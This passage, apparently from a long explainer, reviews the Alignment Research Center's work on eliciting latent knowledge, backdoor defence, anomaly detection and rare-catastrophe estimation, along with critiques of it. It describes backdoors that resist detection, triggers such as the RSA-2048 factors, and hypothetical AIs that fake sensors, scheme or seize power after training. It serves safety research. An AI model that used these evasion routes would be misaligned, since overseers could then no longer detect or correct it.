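where *r*₁₂ is the entry for worker 1 and job 2. Each product corresponds to one way of giving both workers a job. If both workers can do only job 2, both products are zero. If some complete matching exists, the determinant is almost certainly not zero. For a thousand workers, a computer can calculate it quickly without listing any matchings, so the answer depends on a matching that appears nowhere in the calculation.

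Christiano's more general objection was that the conjecture covers every circuit, so it would have consequences for number theory, dynamical systems and neural networks. He had never seen anything quite like it, and sweeping claims of this kind are usually false. The lack of counterexamples would count for more if many people had looked, but nobody can search properly until someone defines "distinct mechanisms". Researchers may also be tempted to adjust the definition whenever an awkward case appears, by deciding that its mechanisms were not really distinct.

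ARC's researchers did not expect mechanisms to come in neat units. In a 2023 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast AXRP, Mark Xu of ARC said that a network would probably contain a layered mess of interacting mechanisms, and that nobody could point to a program and count them. Christiano similarly told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that year that deception would probably involve the same circuits interacting in a surprising way, rather than a separate circuit switching on.

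His other main reason for doubt was that discriminators are hard to find, so his 20% was apparently the probability that they exist and can be found. He didn't calculate the estimate, but his reasons support a figure well below 50%. He thought 20% was high enough to keep the conjecture a significant priority until ARC could rule it out.

### Preventing tampering without the conjecture

In the same essay, Christiano described three fallbacks in case mechanisms are sometimes indistinguishable.

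Developers could make the sensors so hard to fool that doing the task honestly is easier. They could install many redundant sensors and have AI systems look for weaknesses in them. People would only need to judge afterwards whether a set of recorded actions and observations might involve tampering, and they could reject anything suspicious, so a sensor would not have to detect a robot rebellion reliably. It is hard to imagine a human rebellion today that succeeds without leaving any trace. Some frightening plans also depend on building another AI to do the tampering, and overseers could watch for that.

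Christiano had two objections to relying on this. If a "sensor reading" means whatever ends up in a dataset in some data centre, then a successful rebellion could rewrite the dataset, and no physical sensor would help. He was also frightened by the idea of a world in which the most capable AI systems in effect want to tamper and only the balance of physical power stops them. One mistaken assumption or outside shock might upset that balance.

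A less demanding aim is to make tampering impossible to do by accident. Suppose a random plan has a one-in-a-million chance of protecting the diamond and a one-in-a-trillion chance of tampering convincingly. A planner that tries random plans and accepts the first one with a good forecast would tamper about once per million accepted plans. Making the plans more competent in general would raise both chances. Tampering would become common only if something in the planner specifically favoured it, and developers might be able to detect that even if the predictor treats both outcomes alike.

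Deliberate misbehaviour might show up in the reasons for a model's behaviour. Filan asked Xu about an AI that behaves well at first but plans to take over on day 50. Xu supposed that the AI checks the date every day and that training ends on day 40. Any adequate explanation of its good behaviour in training must then mention that the check always gave the same answer. On day 50 the answer changes and the explanation no longer applies, so a detector can flag the change without knowing what the AI is about to do. But a detector that flags every change in something that stayed constant during training would also flag a harmless AI that encounters a new date.

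Christiano thought the hard part was showing that a planner that deliberately tampers must contain a usable distinction between tampering and success. If a predictor can forecast success without distinguishing the two, perhaps a planner can propose successful plans without doing so. But he could not easily turn the primality example into an example of such a planner, which suggested that the step from predictor to planner might matter.

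Christiano's last fallback was to assume that the AI knows what is going on. Researchers would define knowledge so that a dangerous AI counts as knowing that it is disempowering people, design a method that detects any tampering the AI knows about, and then verify that the AI understands its situation. Whether a number is prime may be a raw fact with little internal structure, but a model that predicts people and cameras well presumably has a detailed picture of how they work. If such a picture always makes tampering distinguishable, developers could monitor whether their AI has it. Christiano called this a vague catch-all, but thought it deserved attention because it would be so strange for an AI to tamper without knowing it.

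### Why the 20% does not replace the 50%

The 20% measures something different from the 50% Christiano had given a year earlier. The 50% was the chance that any worst-case solution to ELK exists, while the 20% was for a single general principle that, with ARC's other steps, would be enough to deal with tampering. If that principle is false, a narrower one might still hold for sensors, or a solution might use one of the fallbacks.

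Someone can hold both numbers at once. Suppose, generously, that the principle would guarantee a solution if it were true. Let *q* be the chance of a solution if it is false. Then

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × *q* = 0.5,

which gives *q* ≈ 0.38. Keeping the 50% therefore requires a fair amount of confidence in the other routes. Christiano did not put a number on them, and his argument that almost every approach would face the same obstacle is a reason to be cautious.

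However, the worst cases for the conjecture may not be cases of ELK, because a predictor that resembles the Fermat test arguably doesn't know whether the sensor readings are accurate. For this reason, the third fallback is close to the original problem. A method could solve ELK as ARC first stated it and still leave people exposed to tampering that their AI doesn't know about. The hardened sensors, by contrast, might keep people safe without eliciting any knowledge, so they would not count towards the 50%.

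### What can a defender prove about backdoors?

ARC's later work on backdoors replaced the vague idea of a mechanism with something mathematicians can define. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied the following game:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function *f* that answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance selects one input from that distribution, *x*\*, as the trigger.
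3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* that gives a different answer from *f* on the trigger, but disagrees with *f* on no more than a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with a 50% chance, and has to say which.

The defender sees the complete workings of the function it receives. The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could take two functions that differ on one input and call either of them the original, and the defender would have no way to tell which one was backdoored.

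With unlimited computation, the defender's best chance of winning is

1 − (a constant) × *d* × ε,

or 50% if that is higher. Here *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function matching every possible set of answers. For neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters.

The defender's winning strategy is to learn many new copies of the function, each from a limited number of examples, and flag the suspicious input if most copies disagree with the function's answer. Suppose that *d* is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The proof uses about 200,000 examples for each copy, so there is at most a 20% chance that a copy's examples include an input on which *f* and *f*\* disagree. Most copies are therefore close to the original function, and the proof guarantees that the defender wins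 about 98.5% of the time in this case.

That strategy takes exponential time in general, but it is efficient for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. Christiano and colleagues also proved that no efficient defence exists for all reasonably sized circuits, assuming that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation is the kind of scrambling that also defeated some of the contest entries.

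The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose answers look random to anyone without its secret key. It then "punctures" the key, making a new key that works everywhere except at the trigger and reveals nothing about the answer there. Finally, it writes in the wrong answer for the trigger and scrambles the whole circuit. If the attacker had written in the right answer instead, the circuit would behave exactly like the original, so the scrambling would hide the change. The defender also can't detect a switch from the right answer to the wrong one, because without the full key the right answer looks like a random bit. A defender that runs in polynomial time can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing.

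This looks very like the counterexample Christiano wanted in 2022. The circuit calculates most of its answers and takes one from a planted exception, and no efficient defender can tell which kind of answer it is seeing. But for any particular backdoored circuit, a tiny program can tell them apart by storing the trigger and checking whether the input matches it. As with primality, the discriminator exists but is hard to find. The theorem rules out a general method for finding such programs from the circuit alone.

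The Alignment Research Center (ARC) might have more than the circuit to work with. A defender who had the original, unpunctured key could easily calculate the right answer and see that the circuit gives a different one. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the key to a record of how a model was trained. Developers can observe all of training, so they may detect things that are hidden in the finished model. This fits ARC's plan to search for explanations while training the model. However, nobody has shown that a training record is as useful as a key, and the theorem makes it look unwise to expect an explanation-finder to work in every case if it is given only the finished network.

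### Spotting a backdoor from how the answer arises

A defender doesn't always need to learn copies of a function. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests on the input, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that takes no longer than running the tree once. It counts the tests made before the answer and flags the input if there were too many.

Suppose that inputs are random strings of bits and a tree has 1,000 possible end points. An input reaches any given end point at depth 30 or more with a probability of at most 2⁻³⁰, so the chance of reaching any of them is less than one in a million. Now let *k* be the depth at which the trigger ends up in the original tree, and *k*\* its depth in the backdoored tree. Every input that gives the same answers to these *k* + *k*\* questions ends up in the same two places, so the trees disagree on all of them. That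 is at least a fraction 2^−(*k* + *k*\*) of all inputs, and therefore

*k* + *k*\* ≥ log₂(1/ε).

If ε is 2⁻⁶⁰, the two depths add up to at least 60. The trigger is random, so *k* is almost certainly below 30, which means *k*\* is above 30 and the defender catches it.

The researchers called this a "mechanistic" defence because it uses the way the tree reaches its answer. It is the kind of method ARC hoped to extend to networks, but a simple extension fails even for formulas made of AND and OR gates. One might flag an input if some gate receives an unusual combination of signals. Thomas Read found a family of formulas that defeats this. The version with four inputs is

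((*x*₁ or *x*₄*x*₂)*x*₂ or *x*₄*x*₃)*x*₃,

where writing two terms side by side means "and". It gives the same answers as the simple formula *x*₄*x*₃ except on the input 1, 1, 1, 0. With more inputs, the exception becomes extremely rare, yet every gate still receives each combination of signals at least one time in eight. Nothing inside the formula looks unusual when the backdoor operates. Rewriting the formula as "*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ or *x*₄*x*₃" makes the exception obvious, since its first part is almost never true when there are many inputs. A defence might therefore need to rewrite a computation before looking for anomalies in it, which is more than the activation-based detectors tested on real networks attempt to do.

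Christiano and colleagues left open whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits. If a certain cryptographic problem is hard, these circuits can't be learned efficiently, so an efficient defence would show that a natural class can be defended even when it is too hard to learn.

How much these results apply to advanced AI depends on how closely a backdoor resembles deceptive alignment. The Alignment Research Center thought the random trigger was the weakest part of the comparison. A deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by careful reasoning, and training a fresh copy might reproduce the deception, so the voting defence probably would not work against it. The impossibility result is limited for a different reason: ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a perfectly scrambled pseudorandom function, although it already produces networks that are obscure in a looser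 sense.

### The odds Xu and Christiano gave in 2023

Both researchers gave odds for ARC's current programme before the backdoor theorems appeared. In July 2023, Xu told Filan there was a 1/7 chance that everything would work out roughly as ARC expected, and go extremely well, within about five years. His April 2022 estimate of "maybe 1/3rd" was for solving the entire worst-case problem, with no deadline or particular plan. The later figure could therefore be lower even if his view of ELK had not changed.

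He thought the most likely outcome was "we just get nothing". If ARC got anything, he expected it to get a lot, including ways to detect both deceptive alignment and sensor tampering in unfamiliar situations. A partial success might only cover new examples of the kind seen in training. In that case, a detector could flag every new mechanism and still raise few false alarms, because after a million clean examples, unseen mechanisms should appear in only about one in a million cases.

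Xu thought the hardest part was defining explanations so that they can be found. He thought ARC was unlikely to get that far and then fail to do anything useful with them. This sounds more optimistic than Christiano's 20%, but the claims are compatible, because an explanation can be useful without ruling out every kind of tampering.

In October 2023, Patel asked Christiano how likely ARC's project was to succeed. Christiano gave about a 10 to 20% chance to the best case, in which ARC's explanations accurately reflect reality and work for every application it had in mind. He thought intermediate results that would still be valuable were more likely, but gave no number. If the project failed, he expected it to be because what ARC wanted from an explanation was incoherent or intractably difficult.

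That range is a little hard to reconcile with his estimate from the previous December. If the best case required the principle about distinct mechanisms, and the principle still had a 20% chance, then the rest of the plan would need a 50% to 100% chance of working. That seems too optimistic, since the plan's main technical risk was finding the explanations. Christiano may have become more confident in the principle, or he may have thought that ARC's applications could succeed without it. He may also just have been giving round numbers in conversation, in which case a difference of a few percentage points doesn't mean much.

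## Why did a former ARC researcher doubt the plan by 2025?

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer expected the plan to succeed. He explained why in three posts on finding explanations, detecting anomalies, and estimating the probability of rare catastrophes, published together as *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). ARC supported him in writing the posts and recommended them to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans.

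Matolcsi warned that he had never fully understood how Christiano and Xu thought about the plan, so they might have answers he had missed. But he had spent more than a year asking, and Christiano later confirmed that ARC had no clear view in 2025 on some of these points. Matolcsi's most general worry was that nobody could say what the necessary algorithms would look like. He compared the team to people building a bridge across the Atlantic, with some laying bricks in Liverpool by studying tiny networks and others laying the road in New York by discussing what they would do with explanations once they had them.

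### Facts that no explanation can derive

ARC's plan needs an explanation for every behaviour that matters, and Matolcsi doubted that this was possible even in pure mathematics. He and his colleagues had looked at many famous theorems and conjectures, and could nearly always find a heuristic argument about as simple as the statement itself. An exception was the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of four there is a square grid of that size, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The overwhelming majority of mathematicians expected this to be true, but ARC could find no simple reason for it. ARC was therefore more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

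Matolcsi worried more about networks trained on real data. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, follows "Barack" with "Obama". The full reason involves an election and the history behind it, but the network only has to record that the two words go together. Matolcsi calls a fact like this an empirical regularity. It can't be derived from the weights, so an explanation has to take it as given.

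ARC then has to decide what else an explanation may assume. Another pattern in the data is that the model behaves well whenever it is asked to. An explanation that assumed this pattern would be short and accurate, but it would be useless against a model that behaves well only because it is being tested. Matolcsi saw no principled way to separate harmless patterns from those complicated enough to hide deception.

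The same difficulty arises when a model depends on things outside itself. An AI that writes code succeeds partly because its Python interpreter works, and an AI that searches the web depends on what other people have written. ARC answered that an explanation needs to contain only as much information about these things as the model does. Matolcsi could not see how to reconcile this with explaining why the model actually succeeds, rather than why it believes it will.

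He was also unsure how far an explanation could rely on goals. People explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that the staff are competent and that stacking shelves is their job. An explanation of what the vault's cameras show might similarly need to refer to the AI's goals and competence. But "the AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, and it is very competent" would explain the picture equally well if the AI had stolen the diamond.

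### Deciding which facts deserve an explanation

ARC planned to search for explanations while the model trained, using a fixed percentage of the training compute, rather than draw a sharp line between what needs explaining and what doesn't. A loss function would measure how important each fact was to explain. Ideally, the search would cover everything that could hide deception before it ran out of compute. Capacity allocation is the problem of making the search use its compute on the right facts.

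To show how this could go wrong, Matolcsi imagines a model that knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. An explanation that derives both facts from gravity seems better than one that just lists them. If the loss function rewards such connections, the search may use up its budget rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never knew, and never reach the reasoning that would reveal a deceptive plan.

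Limiting the search to the model's own thinking would not help much. Its thinking may be hard to separate from its knowledge of the world, and, like people, it may have many habits whose causes it does not know. The loss function would therefore have to reward explaining only what the model itself understands. Matolcsi doubted that this makes sense. ARC was then studying small networks trained to find the second-largest number in a list, and he thought it was nonsensical to ask what such a network understands.

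A commenter replied that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. A model trained by gradient descent memorizes that "Obama" follows "Barack", but derives falling apples and falling pears from something more general. Developers set up the learning problem without specifying what to memorize and what to derive, and these trade-offs follow from reducing the loss. With a suitable loss, a search for explanations might take a fact as given only to the extent that training had done so. The commenter argued that the search would not take deception as given, because deception involves deliberate reasoning.

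Matolcsi agreed that training tends to find a compact model of the world, but he objected that a compact model can still scheme. He argued that the search for explanations must reliably explain scheming, even though doing so has no bearing on the model's performance, while ignoring countless other details that don't affect performance either. His argument is the stronger one, because the analogy gives some reason to hope for a suitable loss function but doesn't show how that function would single out scheming.

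Timing is also a practical problem, because developers train a language model to predict text long before they train it to guard anything. ARC would have to start by explaining why the model predicts text well, then adapt that explanation as the model learns particular tasks. If a company wanted to keep using a base model it had trained years earlier, ARC might have to ask the company to start from scratch. Matolcsi thought ARC accepted that this could be fatal to its plans.

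### How ARC's researchers answered

In a comment under the first post, one of ARC's researchers gave a personal opinion that the best case for the agenda was a different one. In this view, the aim would be to develop a formal framework for heuristic arguments well enough to apply it convincingly to neural networks. Such a framework would probably be useful for something, for much the same reason that a complete account of how a network works would be. Detecting anomalies and estimating the probability of rare catastrophes would mainly be ways to test the framework.

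Matolcsi asked for a valuable application that would avoid empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, the researcher conceded that Matolcsi was "basically right", because any realistic model that might be misaligned will have learned from real data. The only candidate they had found was a fully formal problem in which one network generates the inputs and another judges whether the outputs are catastrophic. Matolcsi had already pointed out in another exchange that the generating network would have learned from real data too, so the regularities would reappear there. The researcher still thought it would be easier to work out formal explanations first, because the remaining problem would then be more concrete.

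Christiano replied in a 2026 comment under Matolcsi's post. He had left ARC in 2024, and announced his return as executive director in *Returning to ARC*. In the comment, he wrote that ARC had previously expected to treat some logical facts as brute regularities, such as a queen being worth nine pawns. He found this "scary" because it was unclear why "the model tells the truth" should not be treated the same way. ARC now intends to explain everything about a purely computational system, and to take facts as given only when they concern data from an unknown source.

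He also wrote that "it looks like we don't need anything like capacity allocation" for explaining computations. ARC now hopes to learn one explanation, about as large as the model, that covers all the structure the model acquired in training. The explanation would leave out unstructured details, because an estimator could handle them by computing for longer. ARC still has to choose which facts to learn about the outside world, and it would learn whatever it needs to predict the model's loss. Christiano expects this to include everything the model could have learned about its environment. One such fact might be that a calculator gives accurate results, so the explanation would cover the model's actual success as well as its beliefs.

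Christiano proposes drawing the line by having the search prefer simple facts. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, since it takes up a tiny share of a model's parameters. But "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, because nobody can state it as a fact about the data without describing the model. The search would therefore have to derive the good behaviour from smaller facts and the model's internal workings.

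This is a good answer to the crudest form of the objection, in which an explanation assumes good behaviour outright. But it is only an argument about which explanations a search would select, and ARC has no such search to test. Christiano said this part of the plan had received less attention, and that ARC could test it fairly quickly once it could explain networks in purely computational settings. He acknowledged that the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond.

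They did agree that if the vault AI builds another AI to do the job, its owner will not know whether the new AI is aligned, and the first AI may not know either. Christiano said the goal of ARC's agenda is to show how to align systems built in the current way, not to guarantee that all future systems will be aligned.

### Safe distillation and the chess example

The second post, Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), discusses how ARC would use explanations. ARC's original algorithm flags a plan when the usual reasons do not explain why the picture looks safe, but it is often unclear what should count as a different reason. ARC therefore often worked on a simpler problem called safe distillation.

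Developers have a trusted model *T*, which reasons at great length before it answers. They train a smarter model *U* to give the same answers much faster, but *U* may be a schemer that will betray them once it knows it is no longer in training. The detector has to flag cases where

*U*(*x*) ≠ *T*(*x*),

in about the time it takes to run *U*, and therefore without running *T*. There is no dispute here about what an anomaly is, because *T* defines the right answer. The task could be possible in principle, since *U* can solve the same problems and may contain the information needed to predict what *T* would say. Matolcsi understood that ARC regarded solving safe distillation as a necessary step towards solving anomaly detection in general.

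The rough idea was to find parts of *U* that play the same role as parts of *T*. In Matolcsi's chess counterexample, *U* is a strong, fast player and *T* is minimax, a search that follows every possible line of play to the end of the game. Minimax labels each finished game a win, draw or loss, then works backwards, assuming each side always picks its best move. With about 35 legal moves per turn, there are already about 35⁴, or 1.5 million, ways to play the next two moves on each side, so *T* is hopelessly slow.

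Suppose White can safely capture a queen. *U* captures it because it has learned that an extra queen usually wins. *T* captures it because, after this move, White can force a win against every possible reply. They choose the same move, but *T* has no representation of a queen's value, and *U* doesn't contain the finished games that *T* examined. If *U* later makes a bad move on purpose, a detector that relies on matching parts of *U* to parts of *T* has nothing to compare.

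A statistical argument might also explain the agreement without pairing up any parts, because extra queens make forced wins more common. In his 2026 reply, Christiano described a related goal of calculating, from a model's workings, how much losing its queen reduces its chance of beating a particular opponent. ARC would want this estimate to be more accurate than one from playing out games. But even a good account of why *U* and *T* usually agree would not necessarily be enough to catch a single deliberate blunder. To catch one, the detector would probably have to find *U*'s own judgement of the best move, which is very close to the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

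Matolcsi thought more realistic cases were similarly hopeless. *U* might answer in a single pass through its network, while *T* writes out a long chain of reasoning, looks things up online or consults people. Explaining why they agree would then again depend on empirical regularities. He concluded that having a slow, trusted model helps much less than ARC hoped. Most of ARC's theoretical work during his time there assumed such a model, either to supply the right answer or to recognize catastrophes.

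### Unfamiliar defences

Without a trusted model, the detector has only clean examples to judge new plans by, and ARC had acknowledged in 2022 that such a detector might flag a clever new defence. Matolcsi imagined a robber sending a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down, and the diamond drops back into place without leaving the vault. He found it hard to believe that any rule could classify this as the usual reason the diamond is safe and still flag sensor tampering.

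Matolcsi's former colleagues also expected false alarms, but fewer than he did. He feared that a robber with a slightly different drill might trigger one, while others thought it would take something more outlandish. He was not sure the disagreement was meaningful, since nobody had an algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

A sudden betrayal raises the opposite difficulty. If a scheming model always does whatever will help it gain power in the long run, it behaves well in training and betrays its developers later for the same reason. A detector that defines the "usual reason" broadly might therefore not flag the betrayal. It might still detect whatever prompted the betrayal, as in Xu's example of a model that checks the date. But Matolcsi also pointed out that a schemer might already have done small, unnoticed harm during training, so the supposedly clean data would include some of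 its bad reasons.

### Catching tampering by leaving it half finished

According to Matolcsi, ARC proposed to distinguish unfamiliar defences from tampering by relying on the fact that tampering is fragile. If part of an honest plan is removed, the robber may get the diamond, but the cameras will still agree with one another, whereas removing part of a tampering plan may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. A detector could therefore use the predictor to test what would happen if the AI carried out only some of its actions, and flag the plan if the sensors disagree in any of these cases.

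| The AI's full plan | Part carried out | Camera 1 | Camera 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the vault and sound the alarm | Only the alarm | Empty | Empty |
| Steal the diamond and fake both cameras | Steal it and fake camera 1 | Diamond | Empty |
| Protect the diamond and both cameras from a robber who would fake them | Protect only camera 1 | Empty | Diamond |

Matolcsi called this a clever idea but had four doubts. One was that nobody knew how to do it in a principled way, or why heuristic explanations would be especially useful for it. If the AI wrote its plans in English, developers could delete half the sentences. For plans people can't read, they could make cruder deletions or add noise to the AI's activations. Matolcsi thought experiments of this kind, sometimes described as getting the AI drunk, were very promising, but they don't need ARC's theory.

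Checking every selection would also take far too long, since a plan with 50 actions has 2⁵⁰ of them, or about a million billion. This did not worry Matolcsi much, because an efficient search could probably find a revealing selection without trying them all.

Matolcsi was more concerned about an AI that hires people to tamper, or builds another AI to do it. Carrying out half of the hiring would probably produce either competent tampering or none, and the cameras would agree in both cases. ARC's answer, as he understood it, was to remove parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation might include, as separate facts, that the hired people will fake one camera and that they will fake the other. Removing one of these facts would make the predicted pictures disagree. But the explanation of an honest plan also includes facts, such as that gravity is constant, and he had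 no idea whether the predicted pictures would still agree if that one were removed.

His remaining doubt, shown in the last row of the table, is that the detector can flag an honest AI. If a robber is trying to fake the cameras as well as steal the diamond, an honest AI has to defend the cameras. Without part of the AI's plan, the robber may steal the diamond and fake only one camera. The sensors then disagree, which triggers the detector. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no proposed solution.

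### Estimating the chance of a rare catastrophe

ARC's other planned use for explanations was low probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model will do something catastrophic when this is too rare to show up in tests. Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) argues that the estimates may depend on facts that are not in the model. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 test prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together with probability

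(2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹².

If they always occur together, the probability is 2 in 10,000, or 25 million times as high. The true figure depends on how people write prompts. ARC answered that its estimates need only be as good as the model's own knowledge. Matolcsi thought this was reasonable, but it means that ARC probably could not predict how often a model will misbehave by accident, since the model usually cannot predict this either.

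Developers could instead use the estimate as a training signal. An adversary would look for kinds of input on which the estimated chance of catastrophe is high, and training would then lower that estimate. Matolcsi thought simpler versions of this idea could be fairly useful. But he expected that, without an example, it would be very hard to describe realistic kinds of input on which a model might misbehave, and training against an unreliable estimate might only teach the model to make the estimate falsely low.

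Matolcsi's hardest case comes from Christiano. A model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has yet factored, and then it tries to seize power. The model can recognize the factors by multiplying them, but developers cannot put them in a test because nobody knows them. An adversary that guessed primes of the right length would find a factor less than once in 10³⁰⁰ tries. Even a perfect estimate of the chance that the model tries to seize power would therefore be so close to zero that training would have almost nothing to reduce. ARC believed it would need a more sophisticated version of the method for such cases, but Matolcsi knew of no proposal for one.

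He also doubted that the estimates would be any good in easier cases. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested a method loosely based on the presumption of independence, and it did worse than importance sampling, a standard way of sampling rare events. Matolcsi thought these first experiments were worth doing and were not conclusive, but he counted them as a negative result for ARC's approach. As an example of what ARC would eventually need to estimate, he gave the probability that ChatGPT, when given ten random words from the dictionary, would write at least 100 words that end with "I want to kill you". He thought a reliable estimate was clearly impossible because so many different stories could lead to that ending.

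ARC's usual reply was that it needs to know the probability only as well as the model does. After a year at ARC, Matolcsi still could not explain what this meant for a probability that the model never considers. The meaning is clearer for a model planning a betrayal, since it may have its own estimate of how likely the signal is to appear. But getting that estimate out of a model that would hide it is an ELK problem, so this use of the method would require solving the problem it was supposed to help solve.

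Hilton (2025) defended the research later that year in *Low probability estimation*. He argued that rare failures matter because they can become much more common when conditions change, and that methods that look inside a model are more promising than methods that only run it. His example was a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. This is a good reason to want such estimates, but it does not answer the RSA-2048 case. Developers can write prompts that appear to come from 2032, but they cannot write down the factors of RSA-2048 because nobody knows them.

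### The objections that are still open

The ARC researcher who commented under the first post named three objections as the most serious: false alarms in anomaly detection, tiny probabilities "lost in the noise", and empirical regularities. In his 2026 comment, Christiano gave a substantial answer only to the last, and that answer is untested. He did not address the RSA-2048 trigger or the robber who also fakes cameras. In *Returning to ARC*, he wrote that ARC had recently spent little time on using explanations to identify the causes of what people observe, because he expected finding explanations at all to be the main bottleneck. If he is right, this order of work is sensible, but it leaves most of Matolcsi's second and third posts unanswered.

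Matolcsi gave the ambitious plan about a 0% chance of working, while his colleagues usually said 10 to 20%. He worried about sounding overconfident but explained that the stakes were so high that even a small probability would have persuaded him to stay. His figure is therefore better understood as a decision to stop than as a careful forecast. He still thought ARC had a decent chance of discovering some useful technique along the way.

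In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gave about a 10% chance that ARC would achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI made its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include extending its methods to models trained on real-world data, the step Matolcsi considered most likely to fail. Both men therefore expected the full plan to fail, but neither figure is an estimate of the chance that ELK has some other solution.

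Matolcsi also said he would be extremely impressed by a single method that could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and would then have some hope for models trained on real data. These networks can be small. Those in ARC's *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and ARC released the collection as challenging test cases for anyone who hopes to understand a network completely.

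## Why does ARC now try to match random sampling?

In 2025, ARC adopted a more definite goal than explaining a model. It now looks for algorithms that use a network's weights to estimate its average behaviour at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would, given the same amount of computation. ARC calls these estimates mechanistic.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) earlier goal of explaining a model had no agreed test. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Eric Neyman writes that ARC had been producing mechanistic estimates for years without a benchmark for deciding when a method was good enough. With sampling as the benchmark, a researcher can give an algorithm and a sampler the same amount of compute and compare their errors, or prove a bound. The new goal keeps part of what ARC wanted from explanations, because an estimator that doesn't rely on samples can do well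 only by accounting for whatever in the weights produces the model's behaviour.

### Where sampling fails

Neyman begins with a simple plan for making a model safe. Developers build a catastrophe detector, perhaps from a team of AI systems that investigate each of the model's outputs. One optimizer searches for the kinds of input on which the model most often causes catastrophes, and another adjusts the model to make them rarer. Both optimizers require an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is on a given kind of input.

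Random sampling can't reliably detect rare catastrophes. If a model fails once in a million requests, 10,000 test runs will show no failure 99% of the time. The estimated failure rate is then zero, which leaves an optimizer nothing to improve, even though the model would fail about 1,000 times in a billion requests.

ARC began working on this problem in 2024 under the name low probability estimation. Wu and Hilton's first method based on independence assumptions performed worse than importance sampling, but ARC still expected that knowing a network's structure should help. If the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and the model's structure makes them independent, then the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding that by sampling whole outputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while measuring each condition separately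 would take about three million. Matolcsi used a similar case to argue that independence may depend on facts about the inputs, so the example shows only how much structural knowledge helps someone who already has it.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that a good enough mechanistic estimate always exists if the estimator gets suitable advice about the network's structure. Let *M* be an architecture, the fixed layout of a network, and θ its parameters. The network takes a context *c* and an input *x*, both random strings of bits, and returns a number. According to the matching sampling principle, every *M* has an estimator *G* such that, for every θ, some explanation π no longer than a constant times the length of θ allows *G* to meet three conditions for every ε > 0:

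1. *G* runs in time O(Time(*M*) / ε²), which is at most a constant times the cost of running the network 1/ε² times.
2. Its squared error, averaged over contexts, is no larger than sampling's:
E_*c*[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_*x*[*M*(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² × E_*c*[Var_*x*(*M*(*c*, *x*))].
3. *G* is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the second condition is the average squared error from 1/ε² random samples. The explanation π is the advice. If there were no context *c*, π could contain the answer and *G* could copy it. Because there are many possible contexts and π has limited space, it has to describe structure that matters for many questions at once.

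ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but Neyman illustrates it with an estimator whose initial estimate of the average is 0. It checks 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator should estimate 100/2ⁿ, because it has found no reason why the unchecked inputs should also give 1. A sampler would misjudge a model that behaves well only while someone is testing it, because it assumes that the model behaves the same way on inputs it hasn't checked.

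Another of Neyman's examples allows a direct comparison of errors. A circuit takes 100 random bits and outputs 0 or 1, but only the first ten bits matter, and its outputs on those 1,024 combinations look random. The advice points out that the other 90 bits are irrelevant. The estimator checks as many of the 1,024 cases as it can afford and assumes that the rest average 1/2. After *m* checks, the typical errors are

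mechanistic: √(1,024 − *m*) / 2,048
sampling: 1 / (2√*m*).

| Runs of the circuit | Typical error of sampling | Typical error of the mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 percentage points | 1.5 percentage points |
| 512 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,024 | 1.6 | 0 |

Without the advice, the estimator would treat each check as one case out of 2¹⁰⁰, so its answer would barely move from 1/2 and its error would stay at about 1.6 percentage points. Sampling would become more accurate than the estimator after about 1,024 runs.

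The principle doesn't by itself solve the problem of rare catastrophes. For an event with probability *p*, an estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of *p*², while *N* samples have an average squared error of about *p*/*N*. Answering zero therefore satisfies the second condition whenever *p* is below about 1/*N*, which is the range where developers need a better estimate. ARC hopes that a mechanistic method that matches sampling on every network will far outperform it on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit. That seems plausible, but it is an additional assumption.

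Knowing that good advice exists would also be of little use if nobody could find it. ARC has a second version of the principle in which an explaining algorithm runs alongside training, sees the same random choices, and builds up the advice using at most a constant multiple of the compute that training uses. If the two use the same amount, the total doubles. Neyman considers this a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe, though ARC's 2021 goal was stricter, since an honest model was supposed to take about as much compute to train as an ordinary one.

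### Results for random networks

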